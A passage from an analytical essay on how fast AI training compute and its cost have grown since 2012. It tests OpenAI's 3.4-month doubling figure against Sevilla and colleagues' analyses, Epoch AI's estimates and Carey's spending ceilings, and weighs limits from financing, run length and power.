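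Sevilla et al. prefer the two-group reading because Lyzhov had shown that the single trend did not extend past 2017, and because they think a separate large-scale trend predicts later models better. They also think a sharp break in funding explains the expensive models.

Neither reason is strong. They drew the groups in 2022, when they could already see the later models, so a good fit to those models is not a successful prediction. The rough costs they cite as evidence on funding fell from $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, which fits a burst of spending around 2017 better than a lasting upward trend. The $35 million may also be ten times too high, if Carey's guess about Google's internal costs was right.

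The way they formed the groups is another weakness. They first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then looked for a statistical rule that would select the same ones. The rule takes any model whose compute, on a logarithmic scale, is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published within two years of it. They tested two lower thresholds and found that the growth rates hardly changed:

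| Threshold | Large-scale models | Their doubling time | Doubling time of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

(The number of large-scale models varies slightly among the paper's tables, and their doubling time varies with it.) The test shows that the slopes don't depend much on where the line falls, but it doesn't show that there are two groups. If there were, few models should lie near the boundary, but a small change in the threshold adds 12 models to the original 20, and Sevilla and colleagues name 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side. A single bell-shaped spread would put about 22% of models above 0.76, close to the 24% of models since 2016 that are in their large-scale group.

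The gap between the large-scale and regular-scale lines also narrowed, from a factor of more than 1,000 in 2016 to about 30 by early 2022. At their fitted growth rates, they would meet in about 2027, which would be odd if they described two separate kinds of project. Sevilla and colleagues were themselves "not confident in the distinction".

### The two AlphaGo systems

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero have a large effect on any estimate for these years. A reader raised this in an online discussion of the paper. In the paper's dataset, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any system before it. AlphaGo Zero doubled that within the year and kept the record until August 2021. These two points made growth look steep in 2018, when they were at the end of the trend line, and slow by 2022, when they were in the first half of the large-scale period. One author replied that he was sympathetic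 to the view that both systems were off the trend. He said that leaving them out of the fit to all models did not change the typical slope but made it much less noisy.

The paper has a separate analysis of record-setting models, those trained with more compute than any before them. For 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues write that the doubling time is one year with the two AlphaGo systems included, but their table gives 8.5 months. The table's figure is closer, because the trend in the table rises from 4 × 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, which is 250-fold in about six years, or a doubling every nine months.

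Without the two systems, the doubling time is 7.5 months, so the typical estimate moves by only about a month. The uncertainty changes far more, since the interval with them included runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months, which is too wide to be useful. Removing them raises the share of the variation that the straight line explains from 66% to 93%. It also raises the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because models that fell short of AlphaGo Zero now count as records.

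From 2009 to 2016, the training compute of record-setting models doubled every 7.2 months, almost the same as the 7.5 months afterward. This suggests that frontier compute grew steadily before and after a single large jump in about 2015 and 2016. That pattern would also explain OpenAI's 3.4-month figure. Five years of doubling about every seven months accounts for eight or nine of the 18 doublings between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and a jump of several hundred-fold accounts for the rest. However, Sevilla and colleagues warn against relying on record-setting models because a few unusually large projects can dominate such a small sample.

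There are reasons to leave the two systems out besides the better fit. Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend among game-playing systems, while training compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision models and every 4.8 months for language models. In its 2024 update, Epoch AI excluded the two systems as not typical of modern machine learning, which raised its estimate of growth in frontier compute after 2018 from 3.3 to 4.2 times a year. But OpenAI's headline figure, a 300,000-fold increase, was calculated from AlphaGo Zero's compute, so excluding that system as an outlier means giving up the figure too.

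### Why the largest models might have slowed

The slower growth of large-scale models may be noise, since there are so few of them. Sevilla and colleagues suggest several causes in case it is real, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. In 2021, GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price, and Nvidia struggled to supply its A100. A commenter under Lyzhov's post had passed on a similar suggestion, that disruptions in supply and demand might be temporarily slowing growth. But Lyzhov's slowdown began in 2018, two years before the shortage, so the shortage can explain only part of it.

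Engineering is a better candidate for the earlier years. Dividing a model among many chips takes a specialized team, and mistakes are expensive. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but could not afford to retrain the model.

Budgets may also have kept companies from doing larger training runs. Google's T5 language project was far from the largest, but its computing may have cost $10 million. Microsoft had given OpenAI $500 million in cloud credits, and if that was OpenAI's whole computing budget, it had to cover every experiment as well as the largest run.

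Finally, companies may have trained larger models without publishing them. If so, growth slowed less than it appeared to, and neither Lyzhov nor Sevilla and colleagues could have detected this from published papers.

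## What did training compute and its cost do after 2018?

Growth resumed after the pause between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but it never returned to the 3.4-month trend. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 65 months after DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero. If the trend had held, training compute would have grown about 570,000-fold over those 65 months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 130 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. The largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

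| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Actual growth since AlphaGo Zero | Growth on the 3.4-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2 | 560 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 130 | 570,000 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3,100 | 170 million |

Lohn and Musser's fitted line runs about 50 times lower, but GPT-4 still falls short of it by a factor of about 80 and Grok 4 by a factor of about 1,000. GPT-4 also falls short if the trend is restarted from GPT-3, because ten doublings in 34 months would have given it about 15 times as much training compute as it had.

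The measured growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Training compute doubled every nine months from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, but every five months from AlexNet to GPT-4, which looks much closer to OpenAI's figure. But the five-month average combines 18 doublings in the first five years with only seven in the next five and a half.

Training Grok 4 took about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. That is close to Carey's milestone of roughly 7 million, the compute needed to simulate a human brain through an 18-year childhood. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, a training run would have reached that milestone in early 2021. The 2019 reply to Garfinkel had forecast a project of 10^25 FLOP within five years, and GPT-4 passed that level in four.

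### Four to five times a year

Epoch AI's 2024 update used three times as many compute estimates as it had in 2022. It found that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest when released, the factor was 5.3. In separate fits for each company's largest models, compute grew fivefold a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sevenfold at Meta. Epoch AI summarized these results as growth of four to five times a year, or a doubling every five to six months.

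Training compute for frontier models grew 4.2 times a year after 2018, which was slower than before, though the date of the slowdown is uncertain by more than a year in each direction. Growth may have slowed because early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly, but beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation.

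Training compute for language models grew much faster, at 9.5 times a year from June 2017, but it started far below the frontier. Once the largest language models reached the frontier around mid-2020, their compute growth slowed to roughly five times a year.

Epoch AI checked its result by extrapolating from GPT-3. Growth of four times a year would give a model of 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and growth of five times a year would give 3 × 10^25. GPT-4 falls between the two. This is a fairly easy test, because the data behind those growth rates include GPT-4. Data from only the models released before GPT-3 give rates of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Extrapolating at those rates gives about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so a careful forecaster in 2020 could have come within a factor of about three of GPT-4.

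Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the newest estimate, which is almost the same. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. However, little of the evidence is recent. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Grok 4 raised the record by only about a tenth. Had the record grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have stopped releasing the figures that would show it continuing.

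### Secret figures and a blurred definition

Few leading developers now publish enough detail to calculate a model's training compute. When Epoch AI knows neither the model's size nor the hardware, it estimates compute from test scores. It fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute it knows, uses the curve to estimate compute from each of the new model's scores, and takes the median estimate. In trials on models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.

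Reasonable estimates of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of about two to nine. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, however, Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At about 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilization, that would be 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. At the upper end, GPT-4.5 would hold the record for training compute instead of Grok 4.

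Newer models do not always use more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in training methods. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, then post-train it to behave usefully. Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to teach models to reason through problems at length using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. With these methods, a model could match the performance of one with roughly ten times as much pre-training.

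OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so a smaller final run doesn't mean the company was using less compute overall.

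Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop, but there is little public evidence of whether it did. In September 2026, PC Gamer reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said 100,000 Nvidia GPUs trained GPT-6 Astra. If those chips were only as fast as H100s and ran for 100 days at 40% utilization, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is less than Grok 4 used, but if they were twice as fast, the total would be more than Grok 4 used.

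Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say what belongs to a training run. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, the organization's head of data, Yafah Edelman, described Grok 4 as Grok 3 with additional reinforcement learning, which she thought had used less compute than Grok 3. Grok 4 is therefore the largest run only if its total includes Grok 3's compute. A similar question is whether to count the compute a large model uses to write training text for a smaller one. The same question had already come up with the compute used to generate AlphaGo Zero's practice games.

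### Hernandez on the slowdown in spending

In an August 2023 interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?*, Danny Hernandez attributed about 40,000-fold of the original growth to higher spending and only about eightfold to Moore's law. Multiplied together, these factors give 320,000, close to the 300,000 in OpenAI's headline. Over the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the 40,000-fold increase works out to spending multiplying by about eight each year.

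Hernandez said that growth in spending on the largest models had since slowed from "maybe 8x" a year to two to four times a year. He cautioned that much of the information was private, but his range fits the compute data. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, spending growth of two to four times a year gives compute growth of about three to six times a year, and Epoch AI's estimate is in the middle of that range.

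He expected commercial excitement to sustain this growth for at least a few more years. Published estimates at the time put the most expensive runs at $20 million to $100 million. If costs grew two to four times a year, they would soon reach billions and then tens of billions of dollars. He compared this with a new chip factory, which he said might cost $20 billion to $40 billion, and thought spending would have to taper off at some point. He was much more confident about hardware and algorithms, calling it a safe bet that hardware would keep getting cheaper and algorithms better at their current rates for perhaps ten or 20 years.

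### The cost of a run, a machine and a year

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) made the most detailed estimates of what training runs had cost. It added the cost of electricity to the value that the chips, servers and network equipment lost during each run, based on their purchase price. By this measure, the cost of training frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate.

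A run costs far less than the machine it runs on, because the owner can use the machine again. Companies also run many experiments and serve their users, so a year's computing bill covers much more than the largest run:

| What the money buys | Estimates |
|---|---|
| One final training run | AlphaGo Zero, $600,000; GPT-4, $40 million; Grok 4, about $500 million |
| The machine | GPT-4's hardware, $800 million; xAI's Colossus in March 2025, $7 billion; Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, $35 billion |
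| A year of OpenAI's computing | 2024, about $7 billion; 2025, $16 billion; 2026, about $50 billion planned |

(The New Carlisle figure covers the capital cost of a whole data center, while the figure for Colossus covers only its hardware.)

Cottier and colleagues consider their individual cost estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and a factor of five for those trained on Google's TPUs. Even allowing for that error, their $600,000 estimate for AlphaGo Zero is far below the $10 million Carey started from, though his figure also covered trial runs. Had Carey started from $600,000, he would have predicted that the trend could last 1.3 to 1.6 years longer.

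### Did the trend reach Carey's ceilings?

The trend broke long before it became unaffordable. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, a training run on the trend line extended from AlphaGo Zero would have needed about 280 times as much compute as that model. GPT-3's compute cost roughly $4.6 million, so at the same price per unit of compute, the larger run would have cost about $1.3 billion, well below the $20 billion that Carey had set as the limit for a company. A run on Lohn and Musser's lower trend line would have cost only about $25 million. Amazon or Google could have paid either sum, though it's doubtful that anyone could have assembled and operated the machine needed for the larger run.

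Staying on the trend from AlphaGo Zero would have been prohibitively expensive by March 2023. At GPT-4's cost per operation, a training run that large would have cost about $170 billion, close to Carey's $200 billion ceiling for the US government, so he had estimated well how quickly the cost would rise. But GPT-4 cost about $40 million, one five-hundredth of his ceiling for companies, so the ceilings can't explain why growth slowed.

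Twenty billion dollars has turned out to be too low a limit on what a company can spend on computing. OpenAI's budget for 2026 is two and a half times that. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

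No company has yet spent $20 billion on a single training run, so that limit is untested. Grok 4 cost about a fortieth of that amount. Epoch AI's assumed ranges for GPT-4.5's chips, duration and rental price imply that its run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. Even a $50 billion limit would have prolonged the 3.4-month doubling trend by only five or six months.

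Carey based his ceiling on research budgets, but the money now comes from customers and lenders. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt funding an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lend to separate companies that buy the chips or build the data centers, and Anthropic's payments for using them will repay the loans. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the chip sales, have promised to cover part of the losses on most of this debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit growth in the near term. There is less evidence that investors would lend as much on AI companies' own credit, since they took on only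 $4.5 billion of the chip debt without Broadcom's guarantee, and at a higher interest rate.

The cost of a machine may reach Carey's higher figure before the cost of a training run does. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the hardware cost of the leading systems had grown 1.9 times a year since 2019. If that continues, the largest system in June 2030 will cost $200 billion. If a training run on it cost one-twentieth as much as the machine, as GPT-4's did, the run would cost about $10 billion, which is half of Carey's limit for a company.

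A government could carry out a larger training run sooner. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, put peak annual spending at 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for the Apollo program. The same shares of GDP today would be about $122 billion and $244 billion. They estimated that a US project on this scale, using most of the country's AI chips, could carry out a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. The 3.4-month trend, extended from AlphaGo Zero, would have reached that size in mid-2023.

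### What could slow growth now

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. A run that takes many months delays the product, and a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Edelman expected most runs to stay within three to six months, which would cut growth in training compute from five times a year to about two and a half or three. Developers could make up some of the difference by using a larger share of their chips for one run.

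The $200 billion machine projected for 2030 would also need nine gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* identifies power as the main obstacle to building it. Companies could reduce the power needed at any one site by spreading a training run over several. So far, computing capacity has kept growing rapidly, with the record for a single site doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

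Leading developers have also been able to increase their compute faster than the supply of chips grew because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total does.

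To keep training compute growing fourfold a year, the whole industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, even as chips became cheaper. That spending may already be about $1 trillion in 2027. If it only doubled each year after that, it would pass today's US GDP in 2032. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. Carey set the same condition for a much faster trend to last more than a decade. If spending leveled off, the stock of chips would still grow for some years and each new generation would still be better than the last, but training compute would grow more slowly than it has since 2020.
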